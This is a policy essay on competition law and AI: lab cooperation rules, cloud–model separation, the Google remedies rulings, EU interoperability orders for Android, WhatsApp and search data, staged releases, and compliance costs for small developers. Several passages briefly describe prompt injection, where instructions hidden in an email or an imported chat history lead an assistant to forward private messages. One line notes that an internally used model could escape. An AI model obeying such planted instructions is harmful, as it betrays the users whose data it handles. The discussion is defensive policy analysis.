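The right to challenge an exchange should also be limited. If companies followed the rules, a court should be able to stop the exchange but not award damages for what they had already done. Companies could then rely on the permission, and outsiders could still ask a court to end an exchange that had begun to harm competition.

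### One permitted exchange and one forbidden one

Suppose a laboratory notices 3,000 accounts sending its model similar questions around the clock, apparently to train a copy. It gives the other laboratories the accounts' network addresses and hashes of their prompts, which are coded fingerprints that can be matched without seeing the original text. Model theft is a listed subject, and the message contains no prices or release plans. The observer receives a copy, and the minutes can be published once the laboratory has closed the accounts. The permission covers this exchange as long as each laboratory decides for itself whether to block matching accounts, because an agreement to refuse the same customers would be a boycott.

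At the next meeting, another laboratory reports that its unreleased model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. The permission lets it share the test result, because the others need to check their own models. The laboratory then says it will hold the model back until March and asks the others to delay theirs too. The danger may be real, but the permission does not cover discussing release dates or requesting a joint delay. The observer should stop the discussion and send the test result to a regulator, which could order a delay for every developer whose model fails the same test. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, the laboratories could instead notify the Justice Department that afternoon and begin their joint delay immediately.

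## Separating chips, cloud and model development

Permission to cooperate does little to help a laboratory that rents its computing power from a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to frontier developers while building their own models. Structural separation would end that overlap by barring a firm from owning businesses at two levels of the supply chain.

### From ownership bans to equal treatment

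A legislature can choose a strict form of separation or a milder substitute:

- An ownership ban forbids a cloud company to own any part of a model developer. A company that already has a laboratory must sell it or hand the shares to its own shareholders.
- A cap on stakes lets the cloud company hold a small share, perhaps 10 percent.
- Separate management lets it keep the laboratory but gives the laboratory its own board, staff and accounts. BT, the British telephone company, agreed to run its network business, Openreach, this way in 2017.
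- An equal-treatment duty leaves ownership alone. The cloud company must offer outside developers the same chips, prices and delivery dates as its own laboratory.

A cap on ownership stakes weakens an investor's motive to harm competition but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example about minority stakes, a cloud company that owned 30 percent of a rival developer got back $1.80 a month for each subscriber it lost to that developer. A 10 percent cap would cut that to 60 cents. But the cap wouldn't affect exclusive supply terms or access to the developer's plans, because those come from contracts.

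The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests separating other parts of the supply chain, by barring chip designers from investing in AI developers or making the largest technology companies give up their cloud businesses.

### The proposal to treat the cloud as a utility

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) want to separate the cloud from models and applications. Cloud companies would sell computing power much as utilities sell electricity, with no models or applications of their own to favour. Regulators could let chips and cloud stay combined if they decide the two work better together.

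Narechania and Sitaraman's precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railroads from carrying goods they had an interest in, apart from timber. A railroad that owned a coal mine had a reason to give rival mines worse service. Narechania and Sitaraman think a ban is easier to enforce than a duty to treat customers equally, since an official only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business. Enforcing equal treatment means auditing prices and service or waiting for complaints, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

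The railroads also show how a ban can fail. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned, as long as the two were genuinely separate businesses. Cloud companies mostly hold minority stakes in developers, so a modern ban would have to explicitly cover shareholdings, and probably long exclusive contracts.

A separated cloud company could still favour some customers or charge others prohibitive prices. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore combine separation with open access and published prices.

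Vipra and Korinek share the concern about vertical integration but are less committed to a remedy. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, they warn that exclusive cloud contracts may shut out new developers. They see a similar problem among businesses that use the models, because OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4 and so an advantage over their competitors. They mention a 2023 proposal by Vipra and Sarah Myers West that regulators study separating cloud services from chip design, chips from the software that runs them, and model development from cloud services. But they also say that integration improves quality control and protects against hold-up, in which a supplier demands better terms once a customer has invested too much to leave.

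### Why separation might also help safety

The forum essay *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* favours having few firms at each level and no firm operating at several levels. Its argument depends on any one cautious company being able to slow the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on having few firms. Suppose the chain has five levels and each firm independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing to support a dangerous project.

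| Structure | Chance that a refusal slows the project |
|---|---|
| One company owns all five levels | 30% |
| Five separate companies, one at each level | 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% |
| Three companies, each owning all five levels | 0.3³ = 2.7% |
| Fifteen separate companies, three at each level | 1 − (1 − 0.3³)⁵ = 13% |

With three companies at a level, all three must refuse to supply the project to stop it, because it can otherwise change supplier. Separating the levels helps in both cases, but it helps far more when each level has a monopoly. Competition lawyers oppose such monopolies. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes a competitive chain as one with several rivals at every level and no company at more than one. The paper and the essay both oppose vertical integration but disagree about how many companies each level should have.

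Open access sharpens the conflict because a cloud company that must serve everyone can't refuse a developer it considers reckless. Narechania and Sitaraman note that such duties usually have limited exceptions, and a legislature could add one for safety. A regulator should decide when the exception applies, because a cloud company could use safety as a pretext.

Independent suppliers could also help a regulator learn who is training large models. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to pass California's threshold. The cloud company can work this out from its own records without reading the customer's data. The company can't tell what the model can do, and it may miss a training run divided among several suppliers. A regulator could look for divided runs by combining reports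 from all the suppliers.

The regulator could demand the same reports from an integrated company, but separation would make them more trustworthy because Google Cloud would no longer be reporting on its owner's laboratory. Separation would also remove a reason to doubt a supplier's warnings. Outsiders could reasonably question Amazon's reported role in the withdrawal of Fable 5, for example, because Amazon builds competing models.

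However, a company that only sells computing power earns more when its customers train more. It has no laboratory of its own to protect from a careless rival, and it could lose a contract by reporting its biggest customer. A reply to the forum essay adds that the hubs of the supply chain probably collect most of the profit, and so will have the most money to fight regulation. The essay and the reply are short arguments without data, and nobody has tested whether suppliers would use their power for safety. Since a law can require suppliers to report, it would be unwise to rely on their goodwill.

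### What separation could cost

Cloud companies have paid for much of the competition in frontier AI. By early 2025, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested about $24 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller developers also depended on money from large technology companies. Vipra and Korinek listed six laboratories and platforms with such investors in early 2024, including Mistral, backed by Microsoft, and Cohere, backed by Nvidia and Oracle.

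OpenAI and Anthropic could probably replace those investors at their current valuations, but a new developer might not be able to. A ban could therefore protect the established laboratories from the next well-funded entrant, the opposite of what its supporters want. Letting cloud companies lend money or sell computing power on credit would reduce this effect, though a large enough debt can also give the lender influence over the developer.

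Separation might also increase the number of independent developers in the race. Amazon and Microsoft would have to close their model teams or spin them off as new companies, and developers behind the leaders might get chips they could not get before. This would probably add less risk than one might expect, because in Gan's race model most of the added risk comes from the second laboratory, not the fourth or fifth. Closer competition among the leading developers would be the greater concern.

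Separation may also weaken security. A company that designs its data centres and models together can plan both to keep the model's weights secret, and fewer outsiders need access to the machines. A laboratory that rents computing power must trust another company's staff. Leaving chips and cloud under one owner, as Narechania and Sitaraman allow, would preserve protections built into the hardware but not the joint design of data centres and models.

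Developers could also undo the split by building their own data centres. Allowing this would leave the richest laboratories with no outside supplier to check them, while banning it would keep them dependent on the cloud companies. The law could reasonably allow it if the only aim were to stop cloud companies from favouring their own models, but not if the law were meant to provide an independent check on developers.

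### What judges did when asked to break up Google

American courts have become very reluctant to split companies. According to the ABA Journal, the last major company ordered to break up under the Sherman Act's monopoly provision was AT&T in 1984. A judge ordered Microsoft to be split in 2000, but an appeals court set the order aside the next year and asked for a closer look at whether Microsoft's illegal conduct had caused its dominance.

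In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine. The government's first list of remedies, that November, included a sale of the Chrome browser and possibly of the Android operating system. Google would also have had to give up its interests in rival AI companies, according to Brennan's *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* (2025). The government dropped its proposed ban on AI investments in March 2025, according to Reason's *Trump and Biden Tried To Break Up Google. Now They've Both Failed* (2025).

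In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome or Android. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that the government had "overreached", because Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restraints. He followed a rule from the later Microsoft litigation that a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. He found that Google's contracts had contributed significantly to its dominance, but not enough to justify forcing it to sell Chrome.

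Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", since chatbots might become the first serious threat to Google's search business in years. That made him more willing to let Google continue paying for default placement, because AI companies had more money to compete for those deals than older search engines did. But he also wanted to stop Google from repeating its conduct with AI, so he banned exclusive distribution deals for the Gemini app and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He would not make Google report its AI investments to the government or forbid it to favour its own products.

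Both sides appealed, but the plaintiffs are not contesting the court's refusal to order a sale of Chrome, according to a footnote in the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in October. They want the appeal court to reconsider a ban on payments for default placement. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that isn't a party to the case, argued for a sale in August, according to MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026). Google objects to the inclusion of AI products, which were not part of the original ruling against it. The department replies that Google itself proposed covering them in the ban on exclusive deals. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

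A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, reached a similar result in September 2026. She had found that Google illegally tied its advertising exchange, AdX, to its software for publishers. This time AdX itself was part of the violation, but she still rejected its sale and two other structural proposals, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*. Digiday reports that at trial she saw no credible buyer, since a company like Microsoft would face its own antitrust review, and was concerned that the market might change completely during years of appeals.

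The US Department of Justice had argued that rules on conduct would require Google to act against its financial interests and the court to supervise it indefinitely. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the department had not ruled out an appeal. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that the Supreme Court has called divestiture the most effective antitrust remedy. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases.

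These rulings make it unlikely that an American court would separate cloud companies from model development. A plaintiff would first have to prove that a cloud company broke the law, and owning an AI laboratory is not in itself illegal. The plaintiff would then have to convince a judge that no milder remedy would work in a market that changes faster than advertising. Congress could impose separation directly, as it did for the railroads.

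European and British officials have broader powers to order separation. The European Commission can order structural changes at a gatekeeper that breaks the Digital Markets Act at least three times in eight years. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can order a sale after a market investigation even if nobody broke the law. In 2009 its predecessor ordered the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick and Stansted. The authority finished an investigation of cloud services in July 2025 without ordering a sale.

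### Author's own example: a cloud company that supplies its laboratory's rival

Suppose a cloud company owns laboratory A and rents chips to laboratory B, earning $1 billion in profit on B's contract. If it delivers the next batch of chips late, it loses that profit, but B's new model is delayed by six months and B loses customers worth $3 billion in profit to competitors. If A captures 40 percent of that profit, the cloud company gains $1.2 billion, for a net gain of $200 million.

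In general, the delay is profitable if d × V > M, where V is the profit on the customers B loses, d is the fraction of them who move to A, and M is the cloud profit the owner gives up. During a chip shortage, the owner can rent the chips to someone else at the same price, so M falls to zero and the delay is profitable even if few customers move to A.

Under full separation, the cloud company gains nothing when A wins customers, so it has no reason to hurt B. But A could still outbid B for scarce chips. An equal-treatment duty leaves the cloud company with a reason to hurt B and relies on penalties to deter it. If a regulator detects one delay in four, the fine must exceed $800 million to deter this delay, or $4.8 billion during a shortage.

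How a delay affects safety depends on which developer is ahead. In the race model where everyone knows each team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, and enmity is 0.5 here. If A is at 1.0 and B at 0.9, a delay that pushes B down to 0.7 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.6. But if B is at 1.0 and A at 0.7, a delay that pushes B down to 0.8 cuts the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.2. The cloud company makes more money from the delay in both cases, so its decision does not show which outcome is safer.

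| | Full separation | Equal-treatment duty | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's access to chips | No motive to starve B, but A may outbid it | Fair if fines are high enough | At the owner's discretion |
| A's funding | A must find new investors | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Gap between A and B | Depends on what each can afford | Depends more on their research | The owner can widen or close it |
| Reports on A's training | From an independent supplier | From A's owner, so they need an audit | None unless another law requires them |
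| Work for officials | Heavy during the split, lighter later | Constant | None |

An equal-treatment duty is the better first step in this case. It keeps A funded, and a legislature can adopt it without waiting for a buyer or years of appeals. Separate management would make the duty easier to enforce, because A would have to order chips through a contract that officials could compare with B's. The cloud company should also report large training runs by both laboratories and cut off either laboratory when a safety regulator orders it to. If the company kept delaying B's chips despite the fines, the case for full separation would be much stronger.

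## Requiring interoperability and access

The equal-treatment duty for chips is one of several remedies that make a company open something it controls but do not break the company up. The aim is often interoperability, the ability of products from different firms to work together through shared technical interfaces. In AI, an authority can order a company to open five different kinds of things.

| What the company opens | What this does for competition | What risk it adds |
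|---|---|---|
| Its cloud, so that customers can leave | Customers can escape a price rise | Model weights pass through more hands |
| A user's data and history | A new assistant can start with what the old one knew | An impostor can take the whole record |
| An operating system or messaging app | Rival assistants can reach users and do the same tasks | A hijacked assistant can read messages or act in other apps |
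| Data about how people use a service | Rivals can improve products that depend on many users | Outsiders may identify people |
| A model, or its weights | Rivals can build on it | Misuse, which nobody can reverse once the weights are out |

### Leaving a cloud or an assistant

The EU's Data Act has governed cloud switching since 12 September 2025. A cloud company can't demand more than two months' notice, and it must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is not technically feasible. It may charge what the move costs it until 12 January 2027, after which it may not charge for the move. The Act does not require the company to disclose trade secrets or compromise anyone's security.

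Free switching will help small companies more than frontier developers. A developer moving 10 million gigabytes out of a cloud at 5 cents a gigabyte would pay $500,000, which hardly matters to a company that spends $1 billion on a model. Such a developer stays because it has written its software for one type of chip and promised to spend billions with one supplier. The Act still allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

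Switching between cloud companies adds little danger. Two companies may briefly hold the same weights, but the developer can encrypt them. A developer could also hide a large training run by switching halfway through, unless a regulator combines the two companies' reports.

People can also find it hard to leave an assistant that has stored details of their work, family and habits. Data-protection law in the EU and Britain lets them take the data they provided in machine-readable form. Regulators interpret this to include records of use but not the company's inferences about them, so the profile an assistant has built up may not transfer. A legislature that wants more switching should extend the right to cover the profile. The risk of exporting data falls mostly on the user, since a chat history may contain years of medical and financial questions. The old company should recheck the user's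 identity before an export, and the new one should treat the imported text as untrusted, because an attacker could have planted instructions in it.

### Rival assistants on Android

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give other companies' assistants the same access to Android that its own assistant, Gemini, has. About 60 percent of European mobile users have Android devices. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on Android cover 11 features, which let an assistant respond to a spoken wake word, see what the user is doing, act in other apps and use the phone's processing power. Google must open these features to other companies free of charge by 1 August 2027, but it has an extra year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

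The power to act is the most valuable and most dangerous part of this access. A feature called screen automation lets an assistant open a supermarket's app in a hidden window and order everything on a shopping list. If an attacker hides instructions in an email that the assistant reads, the assistant might forward private messages. Google warned that giving outside apps such deep permissions risked a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). But attackers can send the same email to users of Google's own assistant, Gemini.

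The Commission compromised by letting Google restrict five features, including screen automation, to assistants that meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent bodies will certify the assistants and decide each application within four weeks. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that these five features are almost exactly the ones a rival assistant needs most, and that Google will be certifying its own competitors. Some conditions are vague, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". If Google has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm, it may suspend even a certified assistant.

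Certification is reasonable, because an assistant that controls a phone can do far more damage than a pair of headphones. But an independent body could avoid the conflict of interest by making the decisions alone, using evidence from Google, and putting Gemini through the same tests.

On 28 September, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and Digital Policy Alert still listed it as under appeal in early December. An appeal does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it, so Google has to keep preparing.

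### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. From 15 January 2026, only its own assistant, Meta AI, remained. Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the ban there. In March Meta readmitted rivals for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban.

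On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. It based the order on an apparent abuse of dominance and a risk of irreparable harm while the investigation continues (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order can last until June 2029. Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, say that Meta appealed in August and that the order was only the second of its kind under current EU competition law.

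Meta complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other huge companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some force, since these companies can afford to pay for the traffic they cause. A fee based on cost would address it without shutting anyone out. But a temporary order is quicker if it restores the earlier terms, because officials don't have to calculate a price.

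Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that, to win the main case, the Commission must show that access to WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants, not merely attractive. That may be difficult, because most people already reach ChatGPT through its own app or website.

The safety risk is lower on WhatsApp than on Android because a chatbot with a WhatsApp business account sees the messages people send it and can't operate the rest of the phone.

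### Search data in Europe and America

A search engine learns from what people type and which results they click. Chatbots also rely on search to look up recent facts before answering. The European Commission's second July decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines, including chatbots that search the web. Google's earlier offer had excluded chatbots and removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on search data.

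Removing names is not enough to protect searchers. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name, and reporters identified a woman in Georgia from the searches under her number. Google must therefore take several steps:

1. It removes usernames, exact times and anything else that could link one person's searches together.
2. It deletes very long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names and street addresses.
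3. It generalises the remaining details until every user is in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

The recipients must keep the data in a closed environment, may not try to identify anyone, and must pass an audit before they receive any data and every year afterwards. They may use the data only to improve search, not to train general-purpose AI models, so the order should do little to speed up the race to develop frontier AI. They pay Google's extra costs plus a return on the capital needed for sharing.

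Some personal data will remain. If someone searches for a footballer, the decision protects the searcher but not the footballer, who is covered only by ordinary privacy law. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission hits the nail on the head* describes a tension between this approach and the stricter meaning of anonymisation in that law.

Google must start sharing in January 2027, under the timetable in the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google challenged the order in late September and asked the General Court to suspend it in the meantime, citing serious harm to users' privacy.

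The American order is narrower. Judge Mehta required Google to give qualified competitors a single copy of part of its search index, along with some data on how people use its results, but no advertising data. AI companies can qualify if they meet security standards, have a plan to compete in search and pose no risk to national security. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to suspend the sharing during the appeal. The appeal was still undecided in early December.

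### Whether data-sharing orders are needed

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that it is not. Developers can collect text from the web, license it or buy it from brokers. According to the paper, OpenAI trained GPT-4 entirely on public web data and overtook companies that had far more user data. Quality can also matter more than volume. A facial-recognition model for a large American city would learn more from 100,000 varied faces than from a million of one race or gender. The paper also argues that compulsory sharing would discourage companies from building the services that generate data, and that antitrust courts can deal with any real abuse.

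The argument is strong for the data used to train foundation models. An authority that ordered Google or Meta to give rivals all their user data would take a large privacy risk for a doubtful benefit. The argument is much weaker for search, where Mercatus itself accepts that Google refines its results with data from its large user pool. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) argues that data sharing should reduce this advantage of scale.

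OpenAI's experience supports the institute's view. In April 2025 its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, testified that Google had refused to supply the company with search results. He said OpenAI was still years from answering 80 percent of queries with its own search technology. Turley wanted the court to order access, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. But a smaller company, without OpenAI's money, engineers and hundreds of millions of users, would presumably find building search even harder.

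The American case also casts doubt on Mercatus's confidence in the courts. The government sued Google in October 2020, and the two sides were still arguing over what the company must share six years later, which is longer than chatbots took to go from a curiosity to a mass product.

Mercatus's point about incentives deserves more weight, because at a price based on the cost of sharing, Google earns nothing for having built the service that attracts the searches. The Commission limits this effect by not requiring Google to share its algorithms and by ending each recipient's access after five years, which also pushes recipients to develop their own technology.

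### Testing a refusal made for safety

Each of these laws has an exception for security. Under the Digital Markets Act, Google may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect Android's integrity, but it must justify them. The Commission can also exempt Google, on grounds of public security, from giving search data to a particular company. In Britain, a company with strategic market status can defend conduct that benefits users if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition and there is no other way to achieve them.

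An authority can test any such claim with three questions:

- Is the danger specific? The company should name the attack, say who could carry it out and produce a test result or an incident. In a 2025 decision about Apple, the Commission held that a gatekeeper cannot refuse access merely because it doesn't trust outsiders.
- Does the company apply the rule to itself? Officials can run the same attack on its own product.
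- Would a narrower limit work? They should compare a refusal with user consent, a cap on traffic, certification, a delay or a supervised trial.

| Restriction | Specific danger | Same rule for itself | Narrower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta bans rival assistants from WhatsApp | Weak; it cited technical pressures | No; Meta AI stayed | Traffic caps or a fee based on cost |
| Google reserves screen automation for Gemini | Yes; planted instructions | No | Consent and certification |
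| Google removes almost all unique queries | Yes; identifying searchers | No; it uses the full data | Deleting rare terms, then audits |

The Commission rejected Meta's technical argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

A company that exempts its own assistant from a security restriction may still be right about the danger. If Gemini and a rival both obey instructions planted in an email, opening the feature to ten more assistants creates ten more ways to attack users. The authority should then restrict the feature for every assistant, including Gemini, until someone fixes the fault. Equal treatment satisfies competition law whether access is open or restricted, so officials can choose the safer option.

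### Staged releases

In a staged release, a developer first gives a powerful model only to chosen customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and a few weeks' head start lets defenders repair their systems. The head start also gives the chosen companies a commercial advantage, and a security start-up without the model may lose customers to a larger rival that has it.

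The danger is specific if the developer can show, for instance, how many previously unknown flaws the model found in widely used software, and can explain what the early customers will do about them. A general statement that the model is too powerful would not be enough.

Officials should then look at how the developer uses its own model. If it withholds the model from security companies while selling its own security service built on it, the restriction looks commercially motivated. Using the model for internal research is harder to judge. This keeps the model away from outsiders, but it also lets the developer build the next model sooner, and a model used only internally can still escape. The developer should have to show that its own staff work under safeguards as strict as those it demands of customers.

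The developer can often use a narrower limit. It could release the model generally but block hacking requests, or admit any customer that meets published security criteria. If places are scarce, people who maintain widely used software should come before the biggest spenders. The restriction also needs an end date, because it protects little once a public model can do the same things. Other developers are only months behind, so a developer that still limits access after a year should have to justify doing so with new evidence.

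A developer that fails this test has not necessarily broken the law. American courts rarely force a company to deal with its rivals, and European rules on refusals apply only to dominant firms. The test is still useful to a government about to request a staged release, because officials can set fair criteria before anyone receives the model.

### Bans on training with a model's answers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Without such a ban, copying their models would be cheap. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each cost $20,000. The copier must still train a model on these answers, but it avoids much of the research that made them good.

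Developers can point to a real danger that the copy will acquire a skill without the original's tendency to refuse harmful requests. This matters for answers about hacking or viruses and hardly at all for translations and recipes, but the bans cover them all. The bans are also an odd safety rule because they apply only to customers who compete with the developer. They stop a careful rival from training on the answers but allow a reckless company in another business to do so.

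The second question in the test also counts against developers. They trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and now forbid others to learn from those models. This is mainly an argument about fairness, but it weakens any claim that training on someone else's work is wrong in itself.

A much narrower rule could address safety by prohibiting bulk collection of answers on dangerous subjects and letting rivals license the rest if they keep equivalent safeguards. Most of the ban therefore needs a commercial defence. There is a respectable one, since few investors would pay for research that a competitor could copy within weeks. But developers behind the leader also hold down prices, and copying is one of the ways they keep up. A dominant developer's ban might reasonably last a year from a model's release, which would protect most of the time the model leads the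 market.

### Which levels to open

Authorities should ask whether they could undo an order that turned out to be dangerous. They can stop a transfer between clouds, revoke an assistant's certificate or end a data licence. Switching clouds and moving user histories between services need only ordinary security checks, so there is little safety reason to delay them. Operating systems and messaging apps can also be opened to competitors, with independent certification for assistants that act in other apps. Search data can be shared with audited recipients, though officials can't be sure of recovering every copy.

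Access to a model through an API is also reversible. The developer keeps the weights, and it can monitor for misuse and cut off a customer. Once a model is on general sale, an authority could therefore order a dominant developer to serve rivals on the same terms as other customers. The order would need the same safety exception as open access to the cloud, and it should not override a justified staged release.

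Sharing weights differs from other forms of access because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. An order to publish a frontier model's weights would immediately let every competitor match the leading developer's model, and would also make that model available to any criminal who wanted it. If the model were no better than existing open-weight models, publishing it would add little danger but would also do little to help rivals.

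## Writing safety rules that new firms can meet

Access to a rival's systems is little use to a new developer that can't afford to follow the safety rules. Suppose testing, reports and security staff cost every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a firm earning $20 billion and 20 percent for one earning $50 million. If both firms had a 20 percent profit margin before this cost, the rules would use up the smaller firm's entire profit. In general, a firm with a profit margin of m before compliance needs revenue of at least K/m to cover a fixed cost of K, so costlier rules raise the minimum revenue a developer needs to survive.

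Some safety costs grow with the business. OpenAI's monitoring uses computing power in proportion to the work it monitors, so a developer with a tenth of the traffic would pay roughly a tenth as much. Legislatures can help new firms most with tests and reports, whose costs are mostly fixed.

Waiting for approval also harms a new firm more than an established one. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month has enough money for a year, and a three-month approval process uses up a quarter of that time. An established developer keeps selling its previous model while it waits.

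A shortage of evaluators makes the wait longer. If evaluators can carry out 40 reviews a year, but four large developers want eight each and 20 small ones want one each, demand is 52 reviews. If the large developers book first, 12 of the small ones get no review that year.

Established developers can also write their own practices into a standard. Complying with a rule that someone must watch security alerts around the clock takes about five employees, however few customers the developer has. At the $400,000 salaries Anthropic has advertised, those employees would cost $2 million a year. If the rule set a maximum response time instead, several small developers could share one monitoring service.

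### What Europe's privacy law did to small firms

The best evidence on this comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on 25 May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the first week of enforcement, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for EU residents. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Websites that faced larger penalties dropped more suppliers.

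Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained the most. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but Johnson and colleagues found that the effect lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million Android apps from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and found that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. The estimates rely heavily on comparing the periods before and after the law, so other changes in the app store may explain part of the drop.

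The GDPR covers small firms as well as large ones, while most frontier safety laws exempt small developers from their heaviest duties. The app study is therefore mainly a warning about rules without exemptions. The website study is more worrying for AI because it found that customers excluded small firms. A bank that can't judge whether a new developer is safe may stay with a well-known one even if the law exempts the newcomer. A well-designed rule can also lower this barrier by creating a cheap, trustworthy safety certificate, which would help the newcomer win that customer.

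### What AI safety rules cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of compliance for a typical high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. For a system worth about €170,000, a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, together 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A supporting study put the cost of a new quality-management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. A firm needs only one quality-management system however many products it sells, so the cost per product is highest for a firm with one product.

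Those figures do not cover frontier training. At Anthropic's advertised salaries, a deep outside review like METR's study of the company would cost about $240,000 in pay. Four such reviews a year would cost about $1 million, a tenth of the $10 million in the example. Protecting model weights from foreign intelligence services could cost far more.

These costs matter less to frontier developers than to the developers behind them. An extra $10 million adds 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would have tripled the cost of DeepSeek's $5 million run. A badly designed rule would therefore do the most damage to the followers that hold prices down.

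### Six designs and the small firm with a dangerous model

| Design | Burden on a new firm | What happens if a small firm has a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Tests, fees and a wait for every model | It cannot release the model until it passes |
| Size threshold | None until the firm grows | It is exempt |
| Duties that grow with capability | Light for ordinary models | The duties apply, if someone detects the capability |
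| Liability with compulsory insurance | Depends on the risk an insurer sees | It pays a high premium or finds no insurer |
| Publicly funded testing | Staff time only | Officials learn of the danger but need another power to stop the release |
| Shared safety tools | Saves money | A careful firm benefits; a careless one can ignore them |

Licensing protects the public most but is also the hardest kind of rule for new firms to meet. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, compares it to drug approval, which he says has shielded large pharmaceutical companies from competition. He also warns that regulators who examine new risks more harshly than familiar ones may delay a product that is safer than those already on sale. The drug comparison is less discouraging than he suggests, because small biotechnology firms discover many new drugs, though they often sell or license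 them to a large company that can afford the final trials. An AI licence might similarly leave new firms free to invent but push the best of them into deals with the leading developers. Unwritten licensing, of the kind Washington practised in 2026, is worse for new firms because they cannot prepare for criteria they have never seen.

A size threshold costs a start-up nothing, but it can create a sudden jump in costs for a firm that crosses it. A developer that earns $499 million and keeps a tenth as profit would lose about a fifth of that profit by crossing a $500 million line that triggers $10 million of duties. Phasing the duties in would avoid this jump. The measure of size also affects which models are covered. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, includes a test of 25 million monthly users in the United States, which reflects how many people a fault could reach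 but would miss a dangerous model with few users.

Competition and public protection conflict most over exemptions for small firms, and the conflict gets worse with time. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train, and the cost halves every eight months. A firm with $50 million to spend can match it after 8 × log₂(1,000/50) months, or just under three years. Goldstein and Salib expect such fast following to continue indefinitely, which would help keep prices down but make a permanent exemption harder to justify. An exemption for small firms should therefore expire for each dangerous capability as the cost of reaching it falls.

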